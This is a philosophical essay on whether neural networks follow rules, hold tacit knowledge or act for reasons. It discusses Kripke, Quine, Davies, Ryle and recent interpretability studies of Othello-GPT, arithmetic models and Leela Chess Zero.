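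Training might supply a standard of correctness without a community. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Beckmann and Queloz report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue similarly that training selects a network's internal states for their effects and so gives them functions. If training gave a direction in Othello-GPT the function of representing that D5 is "mine", the network makes an error when it activates that direction while D5 is "yours".

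This account explains how a network can be wrong by a standard that comes from its own history. It doesn't answer the sceptic, because training selects weights only for what they do on a finite set of examples. It can also give surprising results. Marosi and Antal excluded replies to check from their chess network's training loss, so training didn't select its weights for answering checks legally. When the network ignores a check, it breaks the rules of chess, but by this standard it's hard to say that it malfunctions.

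David Lewis tried to answer the sceptic more directly. He argued that adding is going on in the same way as before, while quadding means doing something different for large numbers, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do so. If a network answers 5 whenever a number reaches 57, something in its weights must make large numbers lead to 5, and researchers could try to find it and switch it off. Inspecting the weights can therefore help to decide between plus and quus, but only for inputs the network can receive, and it can't establish what the network should do. It also isn't obvious which computation counts as going on in the same way, since subtracting 113 from a large total seems simple to a programmer, but the modular addition network uses waves instead.

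### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Different rules can also agree on every possible case. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two English grammar books that allow exactly the same sentences but state different rules. Half the boys in a Danish town learn English from one book and half from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit the behaviour of every boy, and of native English speakers too, but each set guides only half the boys and neither guides the native speakers.

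For Quine, behaviour fits a rule when the rule describes it truly, as the law of gravity describes a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour only if it causes the behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it. By this standard no rule guides Othello-GPT, which can't state one because its entire vocabulary is the names of 60 squares. Claude can state the schoolbook method of carrying a 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that this method caused its answer to 36 + 59, so being able to state a rule isn't enough to show that the rule guides behaviour.

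Noam Chomsky believed that speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state, which is somewhere between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Quine didn't rule this out, but he asked what could count as evidence that speakers were following one set of unconscious rules instead of an equivalent set. The sentences a speaker accepts or rejects can't settle this, because equivalent rules allow the same sentences. He suggested looking for other evidence, such as which transformations or inferences a speaker is willing to make.

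Researchers can get further with networks, because they can change the computation and observe the effects. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers to modular sums but should produce different internal measurements. We still need a principle for deciding which internal differences matter.

### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies proposed such a principle in a 1990 paper about the neural networks of the time. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge, which are easiest to see in an ordinary chess program.

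We can describe a system semantically only if its inputs and outputs stand for something. A chess program's input stands for a position and its output for a move. If they didn't, the program would still turn numbers into other numbers, but there would be no pattern of knight moves to describe.

The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires that when many transitions from input to output share a pattern, one mechanism produces them all. Apple's code uses the same eight lines for every knight on every square, so deleting the line for one jump removes that jump everywhere. A program that looked up each position in a huge table could make the same moves, but deleting an entry would change its answer in only one position. Interventions can therefore distinguish two systems that behave identically, which gives Quine at least part of the evidence he asked for.

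Syntactic structure, which here means physical form rather than grammar, connects these two conditions. Inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property that sends them to the common mechanism. For example, a conventional chess program gives a knight the same code wherever it stands, and uses that code to find the instructions that apply to knights.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. Such a network represents coffee as a pattern over many neurons, and Paul Smolensky had argued that the pattern in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee". If the patterns have nothing in common, they may activate different mechanisms. A knight on f3 might produce different patterns in the opening and the endgame. If Davies was right, a network that handles new positions correctly has no more tacit knowledge than a lookup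 table, which would be strange.

### Is it enough for similar inputs to be close together?

Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strong. Her weaker version of syntactic structure requires only that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, so that the network tends to process them in similar ways. She argues that the embeddings of language models meet this requirement.

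Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They located a part of a language model that seemed to store where the Eiffel Tower is, and edited its weights so that the model placed the tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases and related text. When the tower was moved to Berlin, the model described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Most unrelated facts stayed the same. We would expect this if the model's answers about the tower had a common cause. If each answer were a separate entry in a table, editing one entry would change the answer to only one prompt.

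Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over and others affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other layers could work about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model originally stored the fact. The fact may also be spread over several layers.

Closeness seems to be the wrong replacement for Davies's condition, at least for rules. In the sample Othello game, changing the colour of the disc on D5 leaves the other 63 squares as they were but changes whether White may play on each of four squares. Two boards may also differ almost everywhere and still allow C3 for the same reason, that D4 is "yours" and E5 is "mine". The network needs the vectors for such boards to share a part that stays recognisable whatever the rest of the vector contains.

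Othello-GPT has a direction for "D5 is mine" that works across board positions. The complete patterns differ from board to board, as Smolensky said, but they share this component. This comes close to Davies's original condition, if we apply it to the board represented in the middle layers instead of to the list of moves. In language models, too, the representations of a word in different phrases start with more in common than Budding suggests. A transformer's embedding table gives "coffee" the same vector in both phrases, before the model adds information about position or context. Budding's weaker condition is more useful for paraphrases that share no words.

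The Eiffel Tower experiment also concerns a single fact in different wordings, whereas a rule has to cover different facts. Yao and colleagues' grammar circuit is closer to what Davies had in mind, because it contributes to agreement in several kinds of sentence with different nouns and verbs.

### One mechanism or one for each pattern

Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern, so a network can tacitly know a narrow rule without tacitly knowing a wider rule that covers the same behaviour. The table applies this condition to networks whose mechanisms researchers have studied.

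| Network | Pattern in its behaviour | Common cause found so far | What it would tacitly know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The right answer for every pair | Five pairs of waves | Addition modulo 113 |
| Othello-GPT | C3 is legal when it is empty, D4 is "yours" and E5 is "mine" | Neurons for that line | That one case |
| Othello-GPT | Any empty square is legal if it traps a line | None | Not the general rule |
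| Sudoku | No digit repeats in a row, column or box | Attention heads for particular groups | The rule for those groups |
| Pythia-1b | The verb agrees with its subject | 18 neurons and one attention head | Agreement, at least in part |

Removing one wave from the modular addition network affects sums of every kind, as removing a common cause should. The network does not tacitly know the programmer's version of the rule, which subtracts 113 from some sums and not others, because the same waves contribute to every sum. Davies's condition therefore favours one of two rules that always give the same answer.

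Othello-GPT would know several hundred small rules instead of one large one. This is still far from memorising positions, because the neurons for C3, D4 and E5 respond to those three squares whatever is on the other 61. Every line depends on the same representation of the board, but this does not seem to be the common cause, because disturbing what the network represents about D5 affects only the lines that pass through D5. The network would have tacit knowledge of the general rule only if switching off some part of it disrupted trapping all over the board. Nobody has found such a part or shown that none exists.

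People applying the condition can also disagree about where one cause ends and another begins. Switching off the neurons for one line that makes an Othello move legal also made the move somewhat less probable in positions where a different line made it legal. Causes in trained networks are often less clearly separated than those in Davies's examples.

Even if a network meets all three conditions, "knowledge" may be the wrong word. As Budding acknowledges, knowledge usually involves beliefs, and believing that Paris is the capital of France requires some concept of a capital. People also use a belief for many purposes, while Othello-GPT uses its line detectors only to predict moves. She leaves these objections open and relies only on what tacit knowledge explains. It is a separate question whether such an ability could be knowing how, which may not require beliefs. The conditions also don't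 require the rule to be the one the network's designers intended. A network that rejects only strings with exactly one 1 could have tacit knowledge of that rule, although they wanted it to accept strings with an even number of 1s.

### Addition with longer numbers than in training

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test language models. They trained several models on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on sums with slightly longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

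| Model and method | Longest training numbers | Correct up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, ordinary text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, with number vectors | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with number vectors | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
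| Qwen3-0.6B, with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The number vectors encode each number's value and come with extra training on features such as carries. The column positions indicate only which digits line up, not how to add them. Both help, but accuracy still falls steeply a few digits beyond the training range.

The plus and quus problem doesn't predict this collapse, although Barman and colleagues say it does. Kripke argues that finite use can't justify one continuation over another, not that people or networks will choose the wrong one. His sceptic could raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly at every length anyone tested, or one that passed the paper's own tests of abstraction and recursion, since those are finite too. The results still matter because a high score on familiar lengths was a very poor guide to performance on longer ones.

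### The right formula and the wrong answer

Barman and colleagues tested abstraction with 214 pairs of school word problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model receives the letters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for these quantities and must produce the formula $(a-b-c)d$. It then applies its own formula to another story with the same structure, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

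Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second kind of problem directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formula, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%, a difference that didn't show in their direct answers.

The researchers then replaced the quantities in the second story with numbers of up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems in both versions. It answered 181 of these correctly with the original numbers, but only 90 with the large numbers. Llama-3.1-70B still found more than 85% of the formulas but gave the right answer only 2.3% of the time. These models had often identified the rule and then failed at the arithmetic.

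In the test of recursion, the prompt contained a complete procedure for addition. At each step, the model had to add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, and repeat this on the remaining digits. Qwen3-32B found the right sum for 90% of five-digit problems, but all its recorded steps were correct in only 24 of those 90 cases. For example, when it added 55,900 and 40,560, its steps would have led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460.

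This is a clear case of Quine's distinction. The rule was in the prompt and the answer fitted it, but the steps the model wrote down did not produce the answer. Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. Asking a model to write out a rule therefore doesn't ensure that the rule guides it. On sums of 20 digits or more, the prompt with the procedure still gave better results than asking directly, so it helped in some way that can't be seen in the written steps.

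All the models in these tests are open and have at most 70 billion weights, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode for the word problems and the recursion test. The results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### A missing rule or limited execution?

A person will probably fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their head, but we don't conclude that they don't know how addition works. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on numbers of an unfamiliar length measures both whether it can represent longer numbers and whether it can apply the rule to them, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

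The way accuracy declines provides a clue. Suppose a model follows the rule but makes an occasional slip, and each digit comes out right with probability $p$. It then gets a sum of $n$ digits right with probability $p^n$. Qwen3-32B's 90% at five digits implies a $p$ of about 0.979, and so an accuracy of

$$0.979^{35} \approx 0.9^{7} \approx 48\%$$

at 35 digits. With the procedure in its prompt, it scored 39%, which is not far off. Llama-3.1-70B started at 82%, so the same calculation predicts about 25%, but it scored zero. In Lucie-7B, the drop is much too sudden for accumulated slips. A model that gets 98.6% of sums right with up to 30 digits should do almost as well with 31 or 32, and it scored 13.6%.

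Even a sudden drop doesn't prove that the rule is missing. The longer sums put digits in places that training never covered. When the researchers supplied column positions, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at three to four extra digits rose from zero to 34.2%. Those positions contain nothing about carrying, so part of the failure must have come from lining up the digits. The remaining failures could come from misaligned digits or from a missing rule.

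Barman and colleagues also used a linear probe on a Llama model's internal representations. After ordinary training, the probe identified the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Number vectors raised this to 84.8%, yet the model still failed on longer sums. They conclude that a good internal representation isn't enough. However, they ran the probe only on numbers up to 999, while the failures involve numbers of more than 15 digits, so the probe results can't show whether the model represents the longer numbers well.

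Davies's condition suggests a better experiment. Researchers could find the parts of the network that handle carrying in one column, switch them off, and check whether carrying also fails in the other columns. If it does, the columns share a mechanism, and the network's failure on longer numbers is more likely to come from errors in applying the rule. If each column has its own mechanism, a number with one more column needs a mechanism the network never learned.

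### The case for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that the mechanisms researchers have already found support a more generous view. They start from the idea, common in epistemology, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing through one internal feature.
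- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that produces them all.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers at Anthropic fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described its own physical form as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

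A problem like Kripke's also arises here, because any finite set of texts and pictures that activates the feature would also fit other descriptions of it. Beckmann and Queloz mention two alternatives, that the feature might represent bridges or famous landmarks. The Anthropic researchers excluded these by testing other bridges and landmarks, but no set of tests can exclude every alternative. This is a reason to be careful about saying what a feature represents, though it would be an equally good reason to doubt what a person means by "bridge".

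Under this scheme, the modular addition network is the best candidate for principled understanding. It stops relying on memorised answers and computes every answer in the same way, which is also why it meets Davies's condition. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is closer to state-of-the-world understanding. Its line detectors connect many positions, but they don't connect one line with another, so it has at most a little principled understanding.

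Beckmann and Queloz don't expect a large model to fit into one category. They argue that compact circuits exist alongside memorised text and rough heuristics, and that this mixture limits how far one can trust a model. A model could use a general circuit for one sum and a rule of thumb for the next and get both right, so one has to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer.

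## Whether weights can be read as reasons

Researchers who find the mechanism behind a network's move have found what caused it. But someone who asks a chess player why she moved her knight wants to hear about a consideration that counted in favor of the move, such as a threat to the queen, not about her brain. Some philosophers argue that explanations of neural networks can also supply such considerations, and two others have proposed a formula for how strong each consideration is. Critics think this confuses causes with reasons.

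### Three answers to "why C3?"

After Black opens at C4 in the sample Othello game, White may play C3 because that move traps the black disc on D4 against the white disc on E5. Suppose one of Othello-GPT's neurons is active when C3 is empty, D4 is "yours" and E5 is "mine", and its output weights raise the score for C3. Why does the network predict C3?

One answer is that this neuron raised the score. That is a cause, even if the neuron was responding to something irrelevant. Another answer is that C3 traps the disc on D4, a fact that would justify the move even if no player or network noticed it. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) calls such facts normative reasons. It contrasts them with motivating reasons, the considerations someone acts on, which may be false. For example, someone may eat spinach because they think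 it is a good source of iron, although it isn't.

| Case | Cause | Justifying fact | Consideration acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player sees that C3 traps D4 | Events in the brain | C3 traps D4 | C3 traps D4 |
| A player misreads the board and thinks that C3 traps D4 | Events in the brain | None | "C3 traps D4", which is false |
| The neuron is active and C3 traps D4 | The neuron's activation and weights | C3 traps D4 | Disputed |
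| Researchers switch the neuron on although C3 traps nothing | The altered activation | None | Disputed |

The neuron therefore causes the network's output, while the board justifies it. Philosophers disagree about whether the neuron also provides a consideration that the network acts on.

Trapping D4 makes C3 legal, but it doesn't favour C3 over White's other legal moves, E3 and C5. Othello-GPT's output is also a prediction of the next move, rather than a move chosen to win the game. The fact that C3 traps a disc is a good reason to expect that C3 may come next in a game of random legal moves, but not much of a reason to play there.

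### Ryle's chess player

Good players seldom think about the rules when they move, so the absence of any stated rule in Othello-GPT doesn't by itself show that it has no reasons. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this point about people in 1949, in a passage that Gillies (2024) quotes in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*. A boy learning chess first memorizes the rules and goes over them aloud or in his head. Soon he follows them without thinking, and he may even become unable to state them. Ryle thought this didn't matter as long as the boy still followed the rules.

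Ryle called this knowing how, as opposed to knowing that something is the case. He thought that knowing how usually comes first, and that people work out the rules of a practice later, mainly to teach beginners. For example, people could cook before Mrs Beeton wrote her recipes. On this view, a researcher who writes down rules from Othello-GPT's behaviour is doing something like writing a manual, which can be accurate even if the expert doesn't consult any rules.

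Unlike Othello-GPT, the boy started with the rules. He can also usually give a reason for a particular move, even if he can no longer recite the rule that permits it. Ryle held that we can ask someone what his grounds are for accepting a proposition, but not what his grounds are for being skilled at cards. So a skill as a whole may need no reasons, but we can still ask a skilled player why he made one move rather than another.

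Ryle attributes knowing how to the whole player, so it would be a mistake to identify it with a neuron that detects trapped discs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that redescribing his view in terms of inner states that represent things and cause behaviour brings back the difficulties he wanted to avoid. Ryle was attacking the idea that a person must consult a rule before every intelligent action. One can consult a rule well or badly, so consulting it intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. Davies's tacit knowledge, by contrast, depends on the internal mechanism.

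### Knowledge with a rationale

Gillies argues that deep networks provide knowledge-how. We find out whether a child knows how to play chess by playing against her, and we can test a network the same way. But he thinks deep networks generally don't provide what he calls knowledge with a rationale, which requires an explanation of why a pattern holds.

He takes his main example from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans always saw day turn to night and back within 24 hours, but this doesn't happen all year round in Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. More observations from the Mediterranean would not have revealed the exception. Newton's theory, together with the rotation of the earth, explains the pattern and shows where it fails. The same theory also explains the tides and the movements of the planets, which gives the corrected pattern extra support.

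Many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks became extremely unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data. Their good performance in shorter games did not indicate that this would happen. Someone who knows why a bishop's move is legal also knows that its legality doesn't depend on the move number.

Gillies's case against networks rests on their opacity. If people can't understand a network, they can't connect its results with the rest of their knowledge, as they could connect day and night with other things they knew through Newton's theory. His example is an image-recognition network from 2012 with 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, which he says is obviously beyond human comprehension. But size alone doesn't determine whether people can understand a network, and some smaller networks are no longer opaque. For example, Nanda and colleagues' formulas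 for a network that does modular addition explain why the right answer gets the highest score for every pair of numbers, including pairs that weren't in the training data.

In that case, however, the researchers have the rationale. The network has the waves, but nothing in it represents the argument that the waves peak at the right answer. Gillies is mainly asking whether people can get knowledge with a rationale from a network, not whether the network has one. In the preprint of his article, he considers a network that selects job applicants. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer has to justify the decision. A network trained on past appointments may have learned old prejudices, and people may not notice them if they have no rationale to examine. Gillies allows that research on explaining networks may change this, and that people can learn something about a network from its training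 data.

Language models complicate his conclusion because they can write a proof or a legal argument that other people can check without knowing anything about the weights. A correct proof gives readers a rationale but may leave out how the model reached the result, as Claude's mistaken account of its own addition did.

### Treating a network as a player

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people often expect fuller explanations from networks than from each other. If a council bans tall buildings, we want to know its members' reasons, such as protecting nearby recreation areas, and don't ask for scans of their brains. Brains are at least as hard to understand as networks, so Zerilli argues that the same kind of explanation should normally be enough when a network does a person's job. He is discussing only explanations that help people judge whether a decision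 was justified.

Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, and then asking which moves would be sensible. This is much easier than calculating the flow of electrons or working through its program. Zerilli claims that something in machines plays a role similar to beliefs and desires when we predict what they will do, though he does not think they literally have either.

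Zerilli thinks a good explanation must be short enough to understand and must predict the system's behaviour. He gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually had snow behind them. The explanation "It took snow as a sign of a wolf" predicts many of the classifier's mistakes and shows that its classifications were unjustified, since snow isn't a feature of wolves.

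Applied to Othello-GPT, this approach can rule out some explanations. If the network wanted to win, it should favour strong moves, but after training on random games it gives all legal moves about the same probability. "It knows the rules and tries to name a legal move" fits this behaviour much better. But that explanation would fit equally well whether the network used one general computation or hundreds of separate line detectors, so we can't use it to tell which one Othello-GPT uses. Zerilli accepts that people need to look inside a system to repair or improve it.

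His standard also allows an explanation to cite something the system doesn't use. A model might predict whether prisoners will reoffend from their age and criminal history, which correlate with race, without receiving race as an input. Zerilli says citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if race predicted the scores. Citing it may well help someone who wants to challenge the scores. But if a motivating reason is a consideration the model relied on, race was not the model's reason.

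Networks also differ from people in how an explanation affects later decisions. A judge who gives a reason for a decision usually tries to decide later cases in a way that fits it, and lawyers can hold her to it, so giving the reason helps make it an accurate account of how she decides. Publishing an explanation of a network does not change the network's weights.

### Information that helps determine the output

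Baum and colleagues set a stricter standard. They count information as a system's motivating reason if it helps determine the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. An explanation should name information that contributed to the output. By this standard the Othello neuron supplies a motivating reason, because it carries the information that C3 traps D4, and that information raises the score for C3.

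This view is meant to help people decide whether to follow a machine's advice. In one example, Herbert, a personnel manager, thinks that April is one of the three best applicants for a job, but the company's system leaves her out. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell whether he or the system is wrong. The disagreement may be about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or only about what those facts count for or against.

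This distinction bears on whether weights can be reasons. If Othello-GPT's activations represent D5 as "mine" when it is "yours", the network misrepresents a fact about one position. If the activations represent the board correctly but no neuron raises the score for a square where a move would trap a disc, the fault is in the weights, and it will recur whenever the same line of discs appears. A weight can therefore be at most part of what makes one fact count towards a move, because the network represents the fact itself in its activations.

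The same fact can also count in different ways. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree, as evidence of bad character, or as both. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he doesn't know which role the bribe played. Baum and colleagues want explanations to make such roles explicit.

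A player would say that trapping D4 is the reason and that the empty square is only a precondition. One probably could not read these roles from the neuron for C3, because in its simplest version all three conditions have the same weight and the same role. The person who describes the neuron adds the distinction.

Baum and colleagues also relax their standard when a system contains no suitable process, suggesting that people could then construct explanations by interpreting its behaviour, for example with a simpler model that gives similar answers to similar inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for information that really contributed. A ten-line program for legal Othello moves would almost always agree with Othello-GPT, but using it as an explanation would attribute to the network a general rule that nobody has found in its weights.

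### Graff's objections

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Graff argues that explainable AI methods fit neither of the two main kinds of philosophical theory about explaining an action by someone's reasons.

On causal and dispositional theories, a person's reasons are among the states that cause her to act or dispose her to. But acting for a reason also involves taking something to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of an opaque model could amount to such an attitude. For example, the Othello neuron raises the score for C3, but this doesn't show that it takes anything to count in favour of C3, since a falling domino also knocks over the next one without taking anything to be a reason.

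Baum and colleagues can answer that their definition deliberately leaves out awareness. The dispute is therefore partly about words, but a player and a neuron do differ. A player who takes trapping a disc to count in favor of C3 will also object when her opponent plays where nothing is trapped, and she will stop relying on trapping if the players agree to change the rules. The neuron has one function, which only further training would change.

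On interpretative theories, explaining an action by someone's reasons means showing it in a good light from that person's point of view. The explainer must assume that the person has recognisable beliefs and concerns, and should be able to say, if asked, why the reason matters. If we ask a player why it matters that C3 traps a disc, she can say that the rules require it and that she wants a proper game. With Othello-GPT, the answer is that training on legal games gave it these weights, which explains the prediction but doesn't show it in a good light from anyone's point of view. Zerilli concedes that the "desires" of such systems are rather trivial.

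Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for these methods, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of the systems and rely on them too heavily. The conclusion seems right for Othello-GPT. It is less obvious for language models, which can answer follow-up questions about why something matters. But Graff requires those answers to be accurate, and fluent answers can be wrong.

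### A formula for the strength of a reason

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer a more exact method, which has three steps. They start from the idea that a reason for a proposition makes that proposition more probable, and that reasons add up somewhat as physical forces do.

1. Choose a set of situations, such as board positions, and record one neuron's activation in each. The list of activations, $r$, is the neuron's "reasons vector".
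2. Give each situation $k$ a starting probability $b_k$. Multiply it by $e^{r_k}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Call the new probabilities $b'$.
3. For any proposition $A$, compare its odds before and after:

$$D = \frac12 \ln\!\left(\frac{b'(A)\,/\,b'(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}\right).$$

The neuron is a reason for $A$ if $D$ is positive and a reason against $A$ if $D$ is negative. Suppose there are four equally likely positions, and a neuron's activation is 2 in the two where C3 is legal and 0 in the other two.

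| Position | C3 | Activation | Starting probability | Multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | legal | 2 | 0.25 | 7.39 | 0.44 |
| 2 | legal | 2 | 0.25 | 7.39 | 0.44 |
| 3 | illegal | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 4 | illegal | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |

The odds that C3 is legal rise from 1 to $e^2$, or about 7.39, so the strength is $\frac12 \ln e^2 = 1$. If the neuron detected only one line and was active in position 1 but not in position 2, the strength would be about 0.72. To treat several neurons as a group, one first adds their activations in each position.

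Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. Using 1,024 images, they calculated how strong a reason each neuron was for propositions such as "the image shows a 3". Most of the strong reasons were in the later layers. They then took images of one digit, chose the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and replaced each activation $a$ with $m - 3a$, where $m$ is the neuron's average activation. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time.

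Any serious damage to the network could also have changed its answer, so a harder test is more informative. For each digit, the researchers took images of other digits and tried to make the network classify them as that digit by changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for it. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits, and less often for 3, 4 and 9. In a network trained to have stronger reasons for the right answers, it worked 60–80% of the time for all ten.

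They also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, classify film reviews as positive or negative. By altering ten of the 896 numbers in its residual stream after the last layer, they reversed about 98% of its correct answers in both directions. This high rate is not very surprising, because there are only two possible answers, the changes were several times the size of the original activations, and almost nothing comes after the last layer except the weights that turn the stream into scores for words. The result shows that these numbers affect the answer, but it reveals little about how the model recognised a positive review.

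### What the strength measures

The formula uses a neuron's activations but not its output weights, so a neuron that affects nothing can count as a strong reason under the formula. In the small adding network described at the start, the pair neuron holds the sum of the first two digits, but its output weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answer. The formula would still make it a strong reason for "the first two digits add up to more than ten".

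The strength can even change while the network's behaviour stays the same. If a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, doubling its input weights and offset and halving its output weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the example with four positions, the activations in positions 1 and 2 would then be 4 instead of 2, and the strength would rise from 1 to 2. If the strength measured how much a consideration counts in the network, it should stay the same.

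The strength measures how closely, and on how large a scale, a neuron's activity goes together with a proposition across situations that a researcher has chosen. If D4 also happened to be "yours" in exactly positions 1 and 2, the neuron would be an equally strong reason for D4 being "yours". The strength looks more like evidence for an observer, who could use the neuron to find out whether C3 is legal, but it isn't quite that either. An observer who knew the table and saw an activation of 2 would be certain that C3 was legal, whereas the formula gives a probability of only 88%. The formula also gives the neuron the same strength whichever position is on the board.

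The interventions show that some of the selected neurons affect the output, which the formula alone does not show. A neuron that passes both tests comes close to a motivating reason as Baum and colleagues define it. Neither test answers Graff's objection, since a neuron could pass both without the network taking one thing to count in favour of another.

### A checkmate that the network finds but doesn't play

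In the Othello example, everything points to C3. A network's reason is harder to identify when parts of the network favour different moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that learned in the same way as AlphaZero. They studied its network without the search it normally runs with. To see which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers, they switched off what later layers add and applied the usual output step.

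The complete network solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each with one clearly best line. In many of its failures, an earlier layer already had the right answer and a later one replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles in a separate set. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them and ends in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead.

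An early layer could get a puzzle right by luck, so the researchers checked whether the network had looked ahead. Earlier work had found an attention head that carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting that single connection lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe also identified the later move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. So the network had usually computed at least part of the winning line.

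Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that late layers favoured safer moves. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the original 10,000, it solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random shifts had much less effect.

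They conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the solution. But with the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than stop the network from overriding solutions it had already found. It also makes play more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The evidence that late layers replace the right move is stronger than the evidence about why they do so.

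This case illustrates the three-way distinction well. The forced checkmate justifies the sacrifice. The look-ahead computation represents part of the checkmating line and raises the probability of the right move, so it is a cause that corresponds to a justifying fact. Yet the network plays a different move. A neuron in this computation could score highly on Hornischer and Leitgeb's formula for "the sacrifice wins", but we could not tell from that score what the network acted on.

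The case also shows how reading reasons from behaviour alone can mislead. If a person played a quiet move instead of a checkmate in two, we would naturally say that she hadn't seen the checkmate. The same explanation would fit Leela's move, but it would be misleading about the look-ahead. The internal evidence better fits the explanation that Leela found the checkmate but gave more weight to safety. This supports Baum and colleagues' demand for information that really contributed to the decision, against Zerilli's more relaxed standard.

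But Graff's view also has support. The network has a second output that estimates who is winning. Given the positions after the right move and after the move Leela chose, this output rated the right move higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. We would expect a person who wanted to win, and who judged that a sacrifice wins, to play it or to have some explanation for not playing it. With Leela, it is unclear which output should count as the network's own view, or whether it has one. The phrase "gave more weight to safety" may describe only how several computations combine.

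### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A network's activations can still give people reasons they didn't have before. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human chess players might not know, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrate the concepts.

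Such a concept can be a motivating reason in the full sense for a grandmaster who has learned it. He can play a move because of it, decide in another position that something else matters more, and defend his choice to a colleague. If the moves are good, what he has learned also helps him recognise facts that justify them. AlphaZero need not have had the same reason, just as a pattern in rock can be a geologist's reason for drilling in a certain place without being the rock's reason for anything.

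The activations in question may help to select AlphaZero's moves, so AlphaZero is not as passive as a rock. Finding out whether they do requires intervening on AlphaZero, because a grandmaster's progress can't settle it. His progress also doesn't show that he has what Gillies calls a rationale. Someone who learns from examples may learn to find the right moves without being able to say why they are right, like Ryle's boy after he has forgotten the rules.
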